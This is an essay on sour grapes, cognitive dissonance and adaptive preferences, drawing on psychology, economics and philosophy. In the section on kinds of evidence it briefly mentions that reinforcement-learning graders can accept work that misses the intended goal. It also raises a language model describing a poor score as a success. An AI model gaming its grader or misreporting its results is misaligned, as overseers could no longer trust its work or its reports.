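# Sour grapes, cognitive dissonance and the reinterpretation of goals in people, organizations and language models

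## What it means to reinterpret a goal

People who fail to get something sometimes come to think less of it. The English phrase for this, "sour grapes", comes from one of Aesop's fables. In the Library of Congress' *The Fox & the Grapes*, a fox repeatedly jumps for a bunch of ripe grapes on a high branch and falls short every time. He then sits down, calls himself a fool for wearing himself out over sour grapes, and walks off. Only his belief about the grapes has changed. Babrius, who told the fable in Greek verse, makes this explicit. In the translation given in Fables of Aesop's *The Fox and the Grapes*, the narrator describes the bunch as "quite ripe", but the departing fox calls it sour, "not ripe, as I supposed", though he has not tasted it and has learned only that he cannot jump high enough.

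Goal reinterpretation is any change in what people take their aim to be, or in how much it matters, that makes the result they got or expect look better. The fable describes one case of it. The change can begin before any result arrives. *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jiminez and Jost, 2002) describes a "motivated tendency" to bring preferences into line with expectations, so a person may start to think less of a prize as soon as the odds look poor.

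### Three ways to move a goal

A student who wants to be good at mathematics hoped for 80 out of 100 in the final examination and scored 55. Three parts of her goal can change: how much it matters to her (*w*), the level she counts as good enough (*t*), and the measure by which she judges her level (*m*). As a crude formula, her disappointment is *w* × (*t* − *m*). With *w* = 1, *t* = 80 and *m* = 55, it is 25. She can reduce it without learning any more mathematics by changing any one of the three terms.

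Devaluation, or sour grapes, lowers *w*. She decides that mathematics matters less than she had thought, perhaps because she plans to study history and historians hardly use it. If *w* falls to 0.2, the 25 becomes 5.

Threshold lowering reduces *t*. She values mathematics as much as before and still thinks the examination is a fair test of it, but she now considers 50 a perfectly good mark, so her score is 5 points above the threshold.

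In criterion redefinition, someone keeps the name of a goal but changes how they measure it. She still wants to be good at mathematics, at a level of about 80, but she now takes "good at mathematics" to mean explaining ideas clearly to classmates, for which she would give herself 85. This form is the hardest to catch because, if asked whether she wants to be good at mathematics, she would sincerely say yes both before and after the examination.

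An investigator therefore needs to ask separately how much the goal matters to someone, what level they consider enough, and what they think being good at it consists of. A survey with only the first question would detect devaluation but not the other two forms. People may also mix the forms, and a student who has slightly lowered both her threshold and her interest can look almost unchanged on either question alone.

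The fox devalues the grapes, but he also gets a fact wrong. Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) points out that the fox could have stopped wanting the grapes without believing anything false about them. Elster, the social theorist whose book made the fable a standard case in philosophy, gave the name "adaptive preference" to a preference shaped by what a person believes to be available. Later definitions differ in what they require. Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) requires the change to be unconscious, while Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* requires only that the preference respond to the set of feasible options. The looser definition is easier to use with data, since few studies can establish what a participant was unconscious of. It also fits the student better than the fable does. The fox could have checked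 his belief by tasting the grapes, but no similar test exists for "Mathematics matters less than I thought", so most of the evidence has to come from comparing different people or one person's answers at different times.

Two further terms describe possible causes of the change. Cognitive dissonance, in the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory, is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or acts conflict, and which they try to reduce. Motivated reasoning is reasoning that a person steers towards a conclusion she wants to reach. Both are close to the everyday word "rationalization", which *Rationalization is rational* (2022) defines more precisely as acting first and then concocting the beliefs or desires that would have made the act rational. The definition of goal reinterpretation includes none of these terms, and the student's threshold may have dropped from 80 to 50 for any of these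 reasons or another.

### Four things that look like reinterpretation

Other processes can leave the student talking in much the same way after her 55.

The student may have learned that the goal really is worse than it seemed. People learn some of their tastes only by trying things. *Preference Discovery* (2018) starts from that premise and adds that people never learn their preferences for some goods, because trying something new means giving up something else. If the student spent the year on proofs and found them tedious, her lower opinion of mathematics is a discovery. The way to tell is to compare her with classmates who found the proofs just as tedious but scored 85. If tedium lowered her opinion, theirs should have fallen about as much. If only the low scorers came to think less of mathematics, the mark is probably part of the reason.

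A low mark also gives the student evidence about her ability, which she would be foolish to ignore. But it is mainly evidence about how likely she is to get an 80 and how much work that would take, and much less about how good an 80 would be. A careful investigator therefore asks her to suppose she succeeds: "If you did get an 80, how glad would you be?"

Another check is to make the lost thing available again. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) describes people who work up scorn for something they cannot have while still wanting it. When the lover or the promotion suddenly becomes available, they easily drop the scorn. Someone who had really learned that the thing was bad would turn it down. A quick reversal is therefore strong evidence against learning, but a refusal is weaker evidence for it, because a person who has talked herself into a false belief may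 also refuse.

She may also have given the goal up openly. Breakey contrasts the fox, who concludes that nobody would want those grapes, with a person who lets a desire go because she decides that wanting a thing she cannot get only makes her unhappy. That person makes no claim about the thing itself. Psychologists use the term goal disengagement for withdrawing effort and commitment, whether or not the person thinks less of the goal. *Predicting subsequent task performance from goal motivation and goal failure* lists an earlier framework's responses to an obstacle that looks too great. A person can stop trying yet stay committed, which the framework links to distress and helplessness, or find another path, form a new goal, scale the old one back, or drop it without replacing it. In *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, participants received a goal they could not reach and an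 alternative task, and the experimenters recorded who persisted, who stopped, and who switched.

Behaviour alone can't distinguish open giving up from devaluation, because the student drops the course in either case. It is more useful to ask her what she was aiming for and whether she got it. A student who has openly given up will say that she was aiming for 80 and didn't get it. Scaling back is harder to classify. A student who aims for 65 next year has changed her plan if she still counts this year's 55 as a miss, but she has lowered her threshold for success if she now remembers 55 as a decent result.

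A student may also give an excuse that she does not believe. Readers of the fable disagree about whether the fox believes his own remark. The moral in the Library of Congress text concerns people who "pretend to despise" what they cannot reach, which makes him a hypocrite. Chapman, in *Ἀλώπηξ καὶ βότρυς (Aesop, Perry 15)*, a discussion among readers of Greek, imagines him walking off happily, having convinced himself that the grapes are out of season. Carl Conrad, a classicist in the same discussion, thinks that the fable makes fun of the pretext. Chapman also distinguishes between blaming the circumstances of a failure (the bunch was exceptionally high, yesterday's hunt was tiring) and changing one's view of what the thing was worth. Blaming circumstances leaves the goal unchanged, since a student who says that she slept badly still thinks that 80 was the right thing to want.

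The harder case is the student who says that mathematics is useless but does not believe it. An investigator can let her answer anonymously, which should weaken a remark she makes to save face. Her behavior should also contradict the remark, so she should accept a free place on a revision course if someone offers it privately. This is one reason to measure choices as well as ratings. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to make an effort for a particular reward and sometimes failed to complete the effort. One aim was to find out whether a change in how people value something affects their decisions or only what they say.

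Finally, she may falsify the result and tell her parents that she scored 85. In the formula, *w*, *t* and the choice of measure stay the same, but she has lied about the number. Anyone can expose the lie by looking up her mark, but that check would not detect reinterpretation, because a student who reinterprets her goal reports her 55 truthfully. Detecting reinterpretation requires a record of the goal made before the result came in, and such records are rarer than records of marks.

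### Terms for reading the experiments

Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes a study that illustrates most of the terms used in these experiments. About 1,200 people took a practice trial of a cognitive test. The researchers gave them false feedback, telling half that they had finished in the bottom 20 percent and the other half that they had finished in the top 20 percent. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much happiness, gratitude and pride they would feel if the real test put them in the top 10 percent.

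People were randomly assigned to hear one message or the other, so the two groups started out with much the same mix of ability, ambition and liking for tests, and a reliable difference in their answers must come from the feedback. Those who heard that they had done badly predicted that a top score would bring them less happiness, gratitude and pride. When they later received a top score, they were as happy as the others and much happier than they had predicted. The study thus combines two of the checks above, since it asks people how they would feel if they succeeded and then has them succeed. The second check is less conclusive than the first, because a top score was a bigger surprise to people who thought they had failed, and surprise may have lifted their ratings.

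Preregistration means that researchers file their hypothesis, measures and planned analysis, with a date, before they collect the data. This gives them a record of their goal from before the result, which the student lacked, and makes it hard to decide afterwards that the measure that came out well was the one that mattered. Replication means running a study again with new participants to see whether the result is the same. The Scientific American researchers included a large, preregistered replication in the same paper. A replication by another laboratory is a harder test, because the original team may repeat its own mistakes.

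A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the larger and more precise ones. Its accuracy depends on the quality of those studies and on which ones get published. If researchers publish their successes but not their failures, the pooled estimate will be too high.

To pool studies that used different scales, researchers usually convert the results to the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose that students who hear they did well rate the importance of mathematics at 7.0 out of 10 on average, students who hear they did badly rate it at 6.0, and the standard deviation in both groups is 2.0. Then *d* = (7.0 − 6.0) / 2.0 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow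 a bell curve and one student is picked at random from each group, a *d* of 0.5 means that the one who heard good news gives the higher rating about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Smaller effects take more people to detect. By the usual statistical standard, a study needs about 64 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5, and nearly 400 in each group for a *d* of 0.2.

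### Kinds of evidence

Similar questions arise about language models. Developers train these programs on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually train them further to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning is training that makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent, but the grader or metric that gives the score may accept work that misses the intended goal.

Laboratory experiments on people provide the best evidence about causes, because the experimenter can randomly choose who fails. But the stakes are small, and people may change their minds about a practice trial more easily than about a career. Studies that follow people before and after their options change involve things that people really want, and include their earlier answers for comparison. However, failures outside the laboratory do not occur at random, which makes it harder to tell reinterpretation from learning.

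Organizations write down and date their targets, so an outsider can often see whether a target changed after a bad year. The documents seldom show whether the managers believed in the new target or just found it convenient, much as the fable leaves open whether the fox believes the grapes are sour. Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times and alter its training to see what changes, which nobody can do with a person. But from the resulting text and actions, it remains unclear whether a model that calls its score of 55 a success has revised its goal or only written what people tend to write after such a score.

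## Theories of why people revise goals to fit results

A student who wanted 80 in mathematics and scored 55 can make the 55 look better by changing what she wants. Psychologists and economists disagree about why she would. She may be relieving an unpleasant feeling, defending her opinion of herself, inferring what she wants from what she did, or learning from the result. Almost any of these explanations fits a student who now says that mathematics is not for her, so the useful differences are in their other predictions.

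### Cognitive dissonance

Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance concerns cognitions, the bits of knowledge and opinion that people hold about themselves and the world. Two cognitions are dissonant when the opposite of one follows from the other. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes Paul, who speaks passionately against cruelty to animals while eating a steak. The contradiction makes him uncomfortable. He could stop eating meat, but it is easier to decide that "ethical" meat does not really harm animals.

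The words "follows from" make Festinger's theory a good deal narrower than Fritz Heider's earlier balance theory, which held that people want harmony among all their attitudes. Under balance theory, a woman who likes her husband will come to like the guacamole he likes. *Rationalization is rational* recounts Festinger's reply that he did not like chicken food, even though he liked chicken and chickens liked chicken food.

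On this narrower definition, a student's mark of 55 is dissonant with the year of evenings she gave up to get an 80. It is not dissonant with her wanting an 80, since nobody thinks that wanting a mark produces it. Similarly, a fox who wanted the grapes but never jumped would be disappointed, but he would have no wasted effort to explain.

Festinger argued that the strength of dissonance depends on how important the relevant cognitions are and how many of them pull each way. In a simple version of the rule, dissonance is *D* / (*D* + *C*), where *D* is the total importance of the thoughts that count against what a person did and *C* is the total importance of those that support it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student gives "I got 55" an importance of 6, "my friends had more fun" an importance of 2, and the supporting thought "I enjoyed some of the lessons" an importance of 2. Her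 dissonance is then 8 / 10, or 0.8.

She can reduce this dissonance in several ways. She can change what she does, for instance by retaking the examination and getting her 80. She can add a supporting thought, such as that the course taught her to work steadily. If that thought has an importance of 6, *C* rises to 8 and dissonance falls to 0.5. Or she can decide that marks matter little, which might cut the importance of the 55 from 6 to 1 and reduce dissonance to 0.6. Only this last response reinterprets the goal. Festinger expected people to change whichever thought is easiest to change, but an observer can rarely tell in advance which one that is.

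Dissonance theory makes two predictions that set it apart. First, people must feel discomfort before they revise a goal, so a student who feels none, or who blames her unease on too much coffee, should leave her goal alone. Second, a good outside reason for the effort should make revision less likely, because it counts as a supporting thought. A student whose parents made her take mathematics should therefore revise her goal less than one who chose it. Buttlar and colleagues explain that later researchers built on this second prediction and came to think that dissonance changes people's attitudes only if they feel free to refuse, foresee harm and hold themselves responsible. The need for free choice is the best known of these conditions, but a replication in 19 countries did not confirm it.

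### Protecting one's self-image and reputation

The psychologist Elliot Aronson proposed in 1968 that dissonance is strongest when an act conflicts with a person's self-image. A student who thinks she is clever would therefore feel more dissonance after scoring 55 on a math test than one who has always thought she was bad at math, even if both wanted an 80 and worked equally hard. Claude Steele, another psychologist, argued twenty years later that the discomfort comes from the threat that seemingly irrational acts pose to a person's sense of worth.

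Steele's theory leads to a different prediction from Festinger's. If the student is troubled by a threat to her self-worth, anything that restores it should help, even if it has nothing to do with mathematics. If she wins a music prize the day after her result, she should feel less need to belittle the examination. In Festinger's theory the prize makes no difference, because her year of evening study is still inconsistent with her mark of 55.

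Other theorists think people rationalize more for an audience than for themselves. In a reply published with *Rationalization is rational*, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that people do it to manage their reputations. They cite experiments in which people rationalized less in private, and they expect people to fit their explanations to what listeners will accept. They argue that even an explanation given for show can affect what the speaker does next, because giving a reason commits the speaker to it. A student who tells her friends that she never cared about mathematics, for example, will look insincere if she then signs up for the advanced course.

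If people revise their goals for the sake of their reputations, they should do so less, or not at all, when nobody is watching. But some reputation theorists add that people deceive others better when they have first deceived themselves. A student who belittles mathematics alone in her room could then be preparing for an audience. Evidence of private revision therefore counts against the simple version of the theory but not against the version that includes self-deception.

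### Choosing what to believe

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built cognitive dissonance into a model of how people make choices. They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, for example through the information they seek out, and that a belief once chosen tends to last. Their main example was dangerous work. Workers accept hazardous jobs because the wages are higher, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) retells. They then come to believe the job is safe, because being afraid every day is unpleasant, so they do not buy safety equipment when it becomes available later. In the model, people adopt a comforting belief only as far as the relief outweighs the harm from the bad decisions that follow.

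Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, works through a similar case with numbers. A worker thinks that a chemical in a plant is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. A period of work there is worth 2 to him if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, so on average −1. During a slump his only alternative is worth −4, and he takes the job. When the economy recovers, the alternative is worth 0. He should quit, and if someone had asked him at the start, he would have said that he wanted to quit at that point. But between the two decisions he adjusts his belief to make this expression as large as possible:

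θ × (how good the past decision looks under the new belief) − (the distance between the new belief and the old one)

The number θ measures how strongly he wants to feel better about what he did. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it represents his reluctance to change his mind without a reason. If θ is 0, he is an ordinary rational agent.

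Suppose that he wants only to feel better about the first period. His best new belief then raises the odds of "safe" against "poisonous" by a factor of *e* to the power 6θ, where 6 is the gap between the payoffs 2 and −4. With θ = 0.1, his belief that the chemical is poisonous falls from 50 percent to about 35 percent. He still quits, because staying looks better only when that figure is below a third. With θ = 0.2, it falls to about 23 percent and he stays, although by his original belief staying leaves him 1 worse off on average than quitting.

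This worker has no reason to regret taking the job because, as Yang points out, the plant was at least as good as the alternative whether or not the chemical was poisonous. Regret would therefore not account for a change in his beliefs, and he has done nothing foolish that might threaten his pride. In Yang's model he still revises his beliefs, because he has been in contact with the chemical and is frightened.

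Dickens, in *Crime and Punishment Again*, uses the same idea to predict that harsher punishment can increase crime. When the punishment for a crime is mild, people who do not commit it may need another reason for holding back, so they persuade themselves that crime pays badly. That belief still restrains them when a good opportunity turns up. When the punishment is severe, it is reason enough to hold back, so they do not need to form that belief and may give in more readily to a good opportunity.

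The same reasoning implies that people who give up a goal will think less of it if they could almost have reached it, but will not change their opinion if it was impossible to reach. A fox would have no reason to call grapes sour if they hung fifty feet up. A student whose timetable rules out advanced mathematics would go on admiring the subject, while one who could have got in with a little more work would start to find fault with it.

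### Learning from the result

The student may have changed her goal because she found out that mathematics bores her, or that an 80 would take more work than it is worth to her, rather than to protect herself. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of how economists explain unstable preferences, describes how such information can change people's choices even though their underlying tastes stay the same.

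Learning also offers a rival account of dangerous jobs. Viscusi and O'Conner (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, describe workers who take jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn about them through experience, and quit if the risks turn out to be too high for the wage. Viscusi had earlier found that workers in more dangerous industries perceived more risk. This fits poorly with the idea that workers talk themselves into feeling safe, although they might still see some of the danger and understate it.

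If workers still in the plant rate the chemical as safer than newcomers do, they may have reassured themselves, as Akerlof and Dickens would expect. But the workers with frightening experiences may have quit, leaving those with good reason to feel safe. An investigator who surveyed only the remaining workers could easily confuse these explanations, so the survey has to include people who quit.

A sharper test is to ask the worker on his first day whether he would sign a contract that obliges him to quit when the economy recovers. A worker who expects to learn more about the chemical should refuse, because he may discover that it is harmless and want to stay. Yang's worker expects no new information and foresees that he will talk himself into staying, so he would want to sign.

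Learning also requires informative evidence. If a lottery decides who gets into a course, a learner who loses finds out nothing about the course and should think as well of it as before. People also learn little about what they like from agreeing to a request. Yang notes that in the classic experiments most participants comply with the experimenter, whatever they think of the task. If 98 percent of those who like a task agree to praise it, and 95 percent of those who dislike it do too, agreeing should raise a person's odds of liking it by only about 3 percent, so a bigger change of attitude needs another explanation.

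### Working out what one wants from what one did

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, which does not rely on discomfort. He argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own behavior, so they infer their attitudes from what they do, much as they infer other people's. They learn to do this because others reward them for explaining themselves in terms of wants and beliefs.

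People's inferences about their goals from their own behavior can follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a student is 80 percent sure that she cares about mathematics, then notices that she has skipped a week of studying. If people who care skip a given week 20 percent of the time, and people who do not care skip it 70 percent of the time, her confidence should drop to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.14), or about 53 percent. She can reach this figure without feeling bad about anything, and a friend who knew the same facts would reach it too. The theory can therefore be tested by comparing the student's new attitude with the one a well-informed observer predicts. If they match, she may have reached hers by inference. If her attitude changes much more than the observer expects, something besides inference has presumably influenced it.

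Cushman borrows this machinery for another purpose in *Rationalization is rational*. He starts from the puzzle of why evolution would favor a mind that reduces dissonance by changing its desires. Someone who wants cookies, knows they are in the kitchen and absent-mindedly walks into the living room has made a mistake. If she then decides that she never wanted cookies, her mind is consistent again, but she has let the mistake spread to her desires.

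Cushman argues that much behavior comes from instincts, habits and social norms rather than reasoning, and that these usually encode something useful. For example, a taboo among indigenous Fijians forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman who follows the taboo only because others do may ask herself why she avoids the seafood, conclude that it must be dangerous, and then decide to keep it from her baby as well. Cushman calls her explanation a useful fiction, since danger was not her original reason, but the belief is true and she can now reason with it.

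Bem would treat the student's 53 percent as an estimate of what she wanted all along. Cushman would treat it as closer to a decision about what to want from now on, based on the possibility that her habits contain useful information. If she keeps drifting from her mathematics notes to history books, the habit may come from years of enjoying history, and she might do well to follow it. Cushman thinks the evidence favors a real change in what people want over a change in how they describe themselves, because people choose an item more often after they have chosen it once. This is weaker evidence against Bem than it seems, because if people consult their picture of their own tastes when they choose, a mistaken picture will also change their choices.

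Cushman predicts that people will not adopt a new belief or desire when they can easily explain their action as a mistake. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake need not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. Similarly, a student who missed the week of revision because she was in hospital should keep her goal of 80 percent, since she would have missed the revision whether or not she cared about the mark.

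Cushman's critics dispute the benefit of rationalization and the evidence for it. Thomas and Sarnecka reply that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. Tom Stafford considers the phenomenon overstated (*Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*). Altay and Mercier ask why only humans rationalize if it takes only a mix of instinct, habit and reasoning. But Cushman cites research in which non-human primates also came to value things more after choosing them, which casts doubt on the premise that only humans rationalize.

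Neither theory easily explains the fox. He jumped for the grapes again and again, so if he inferred his wants from his behavior, he should conclude that he wanted them very much. Similarly, a student who revised every evening and still got 55 has strong evidence that she cared. If she inferred her goals from her actions, failing after great effort would make the goal seem more valuable. She could come to devalue it only through what she did afterwards, such as dropping the course. Self-perception is therefore a much better explanation for people who never tried than for people who tried and failed.

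### Shifting weight between goals

Most people have several goals and can give more importance to whichever is going well. Welsch (2004) models this in *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints*. People attach weights to their goals, and the weights adjust when their ability to attain one goal changes relative to another. An injury that rules out a sport should be enough to start the adjustment, even if the person hasn't failed or made a choice.

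A small calculation illustrates the idea, although it is not Welsch's own model. A person attains one goal at a level of 2 and another at 8, and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so her satisfaction is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. Let the weights be *w* and 1 − *w*. Moving weight to the second goal raises her satisfaction, but suppose that changing her values also carries a penalty of 10 × (*w* − 0.7)², perhaps because it is unpleasant to feel inconsistent. Her satisfaction minus the penalty, 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*) − 10(*w* − 0.7)², is highest at *w* = 0.4. Her satisfaction is then 5.6, and subtracting the penalty of 0.9 leaves 4.7, which is still higher than 3.8.

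| Cost of moving the weight | Weight on the first goal | Satisfaction by her new weights, before the cost | Satisfaction by her old weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to move it | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 30 × (*w* − 0.7)² | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 × (*w* − 0.7)² | 0.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| None | 0 | 8 | 3.8 |

If moving the weight has no cost, she drops the first goal altogether and her satisfaction is 8. Her achievements are the same in every row. A survey that measured only her satisfaction would show a large improvement, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong to call it one. The size of the shift depends on both the cost and the gap between the two results. If her result on the second goal were 5 instead of 8, the weight would move half as far.

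This calculation can only produce sour grapes, because it adds the two goals together and so lets more of one make up for any lack of the other. Welsch finds that the outcome depends on how easily one goal substitutes for another. When they substitute well, people put less weight on the goal that has become harder to attain, and in strong cases none at all. When they substitute badly, people can "overcompensate" and care more about that goal. A student who likes history as much as mathematics should therefore lose interest in mathematics after her 55, while one who needs mathematics to become an engineer may grow preoccupied with it.

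This prediction concerns the student's other options and has no direct counterpart in the theories of discomfort or self-image. It also conflicts with Dickens's reasoning about barriers. If weights follow ability, a goal that has moved completely out of reach should lose the most weight, provided something else can replace it. If people devalue things to justify passing them up, they have no need to devalue a goal that is completely out of reach.

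### What theory cannot settle

Dissonance theory does not predict how a failed effort will change the student's view of mathematics. After her year of evenings, she could decide that mathematics is worthless, or she could value it more, a reaction psychologists call effort justification. Yang's example is an investor who keeps a losing investment because he cannot accept that buying it was a mistake. Both reactions reduce dissonance, so experiments are needed to find out which occurs and when.

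The formal models are more definite about direction, but their results depend on how strongly people want to feel better and how hard it is for them to change. The worker quits when θ is 0.1 but stays when it is 0.2. Yang proves that an observer can recover these quantities from a person's choices, but only by watching choices both before and after the belief has shifted. The models also deal mostly with beliefs and weights. None has a term for the level that counts as good enough or for the measure by which a person judges herself, so they do little to explain why one student would lower her threshold from 80 to 50 while another redefines what being good at mathematics means.

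It is also hard to show that a preference has changed. Jacobs explains that economists can test whether preferences are stable only by assuming that people are rational, and can test whether people are rational only by assuming that their preferences are stable. If the student's choices after the examination are inconsistent with her earlier ones, she may want different things or she may be choosing badly. An economist who insists that her tastes are fixed can always add another factor to the model, such as a skill she gained or lost unnoticed.

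A person who changes her mind may not be able to tell whether her preferences changed or she learned something new. Jacobs describes two ways people can get this wrong. Someone with limited time and attention may treat new information as a new preference, since this saves her from keeping track of her reasons. Someone who wants to seem consistent may attribute a change in her preferences to circumstances and look for information that supports this explanation.

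## Are adaptive preferences irrational?

Psychologists and economists try to explain why a person's wants shift toward what she can get. Philosophers ask whether she is making a mistake, and whether other people may rely on her new wants. These two questions can have different answers, because even if she has made no mistake, her wants may not show whether others treated her fairly.

### Elster's argument about the fox

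In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster challenges the utilitarian idea that the best distribution of goods is the one that best satisfies what people want. He asks why wants should decide the matter when the available options may already have shaped them.

1. Suppose that the best distribution is the one that satisfies people's wants most fully.
2. People tend to adjust their wants to what they think they can get.
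3. Someone who cannot get a good may therefore stop wanting it.
4. After that, keeping the good from him frustrates none of his wants, so by step 1 it costs him nothing. A fox who thinks the grapes are sour loses nothing when a farmer fences off the vine.
5. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he believed that he would never get them.
6. So the farmer cannot justify the fence by pointing to the fox's lack of interest, and satisfied wants cannot by themselves justify a distribution.

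The argument depends mostly on step 5. If the fox had eaten from that vine all summer and grown tired of it, his lack of interest would be a fair reason to let someone else have the grapes. But the fence caused his lack of interest, so a farmer who cites that lack of interest to justify giving the grapes to someone else is arguing in a circle.

Richard Holton's preface to Elster draws two complaints from this. One is that the utilitarian rule gives no guidance if wants adapt completely. A farmer might have a single bunch of grapes to give to an old fox or a young fox, where a fox who goes without comes to want no grapes. Whichever fox gets the bunch has the grapes he wants, and the other wants none. If the farmer burns the vine instead, neither fox wants grapes, so all three choices satisfy both foxes.

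Holton's other complaint is that satisfying an adapted want is not good enough. The fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he copes without them. A utilitarian could answer both complaints by counting the wants the foxes had before the farmer decided. But those wants may have adapted to an earlier fence, and it is unclear how far back the farmer should look.

### Sour grapes and character planning

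Whether the fox is irrational is a separate question from the six steps, and the answer depends on what rationality requires. Mongin (1991) considers the distinction between "thin" and "broad" theories of rationality the most useful one for organizing Elster's work. The fox is rational under a thin theory, which requires only consistency, because he thinks the grapes are sour, dislikes sour grapes and leaves. Under a broad theory, a single belief or desire can be irrational even if it is consistent with all the others.

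The broad standard for beliefs is fairly clear. They should rest on the available evidence, and the fox has no evidence about how the grapes taste. Colburn explains that Elster's standard for desires is autonomy, but that Elster never finds a definition of it that satisfies him. Elster settles for calling a desire autonomous if none of the faulty mechanisms on his list produced it, and sour grapes is on the list. Colburn objects that this is circular, since we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why sour grapes belongs there.

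Stoics and Buddhists may deliberately train themselves to stop wanting what they cannot have. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it can be rational. The Stoic has a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and he shapes his other wants to fit it. The fox has only a drive, which works "behind his back" and adjusts his desires to his circumstances.

The two processes also tend to have different results. According to Elster, a planner can fit her wants exactly to what is possible for her, while sour grapes tends to overshoot. The planner also usually comes to think better of what she has, while the fox thinks worse of what he lacks. Suppose a woman rates city life at 10 and village life at 6, then learns that she can never leave her village. Lowering the city to 6 would be enough to end her envy, so lowering it to 1 would overshoot. She might instead keep the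 city at 10 and raise the village to 11. She would prefer the village in both cases, so an investigator who asked only which she preferred could not tell them apart, even though she would rate her own life at 6 in the first case and 11 in the second.

An investigator can look for these signs, and for a quick return of the old desire when the lost option becomes available again. Colburn thinks they describe the typical case but do not define the difference. A planner may also downgrade a lost option on purpose, for example by listing the faults of someone who has left her.

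Planning one's character also has limits. In his preface, Elster admits he was once too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their characters, and calls it hubris to think that one can be the master of one's soul. Some states arise only as by-products of doing something else. Most insomniacs cannot fall asleep by trying, and a woman who reminds herself every morning that she does not want to live in the city keeps herself thinking about it.

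People who deliberately shape their wants may still end up with wants that are not their own. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), David Zimmerman argues that people can also compromise their autonomy by deliberately resigning themselves to oppression. A servant who trains herself to want nothing beyond her duties may have planned her character as carefully as a Stoic, but her new wants serve her employer's interests more than her own.

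### The objection from deprivation

Some philosophers think the main trouble with the servant's wants is how little they include, whatever process produced them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a person who is ill, underfed and homeless but has learned to have "realistic" desires and take pleasure in small mercies. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, this person could score well on happiness or satisfied desires. A government that relied on a survey of either might conclude he needs no help. Sen therefore rejects both as measures of how well someone's life is going. His alternative, the capability approach, is to look at what people are able to do and be.

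Martha Nussbaum, another philosopher of the capability approach, lists capabilities that she thinks everyone should have. She calls a preference adaptive when a person does not want something on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their wants.

The fox in the fable wanted the grapes and then stopped wanting them, but a girl who grew up in a place where no girl went to school may never have wanted schooling. Elster's account would not cover her, because it concerns a change within the person. Sen and Nussbaum can still say that she lacks something important, whether or not she misses it.

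Their view needs some account of what is good for people apart from what they want, and outsiders can easily get that wrong. Serene Khader's 2011 revision tries to limit this danger. She calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that do not support basic flourishing, and is one we do not think the person would have formed in better conditions. She keeps the idea of flourishing vague and restricts it to basics, because people from different cultures agree more about those.

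She also describes how observers go wrong. They may mistake an outside obstacle for a state of mind, for example by saying that a girl does not want schooling when the nearest school is a day's walk away. They may misread a trade-off. A mother who eats last may be as hungry as anyone but care more about feeding her children, in which case her desire for food has not adapted. Or they may fail to recognize a good life because it looks unfamiliar. Khader advises talking with the people concerned, finding out how the suspected preference affects their lives, and working out any change with them. This is sensible, because her third condition requires guessing what people would have wanted in lives they have not had.

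The evidence on how common such preferences are is hard to interpret. LibreTexts describes a study by Tania Burchardt of people born in Britain in 1970. Among those who were able to stay in full-time education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to do so. Lowered aspirations could explain this, but so could a need for wages among teenagers who would have liked to stay. David Clark, writing about development studies, found only limited support for the claim that people adapt in this way.

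### Reflection and hidden influence

In his 2009 defense of adaptive preferences, Donald Bruckner proposes that such a preference is rational if the person who holds it would endorse it after examining it. Breakey explains that, on this view, whether someone acquired a preference autonomously matters less than whether she could autonomously keep it. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practice tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Banning her from playing would do her real harm, even though her preference has an ugly history.

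Breakey also gives reasons for welcoming some adaptation, at least for the sake of the person who adapts. Hopeless desires bring disappointment, fear and the discomfort of wanting, and they compete with desires the person could fulfill. He draws this argument from the Stoics and Epicureans, and sees no sharp line between their strict exercises and ordinary efforts such as burning old photographs or telling oneself to grow up. He notes that even Nussbaum thinks people are better off for having dropped the childhood wish to fly.

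The endorsement test is weakened by the fact that a person has to reflect using values her circumstances may also have shaped. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife does not want to wash the dishes but has a strong higher-order wish to have only obedient desires. If she reflects, she may side with obedience, yet she may value it only because her society offers so little to women who think for themselves. Bruckner could demand deeper reflection, but if he required full information about every alternative, hardly any preference would pass.

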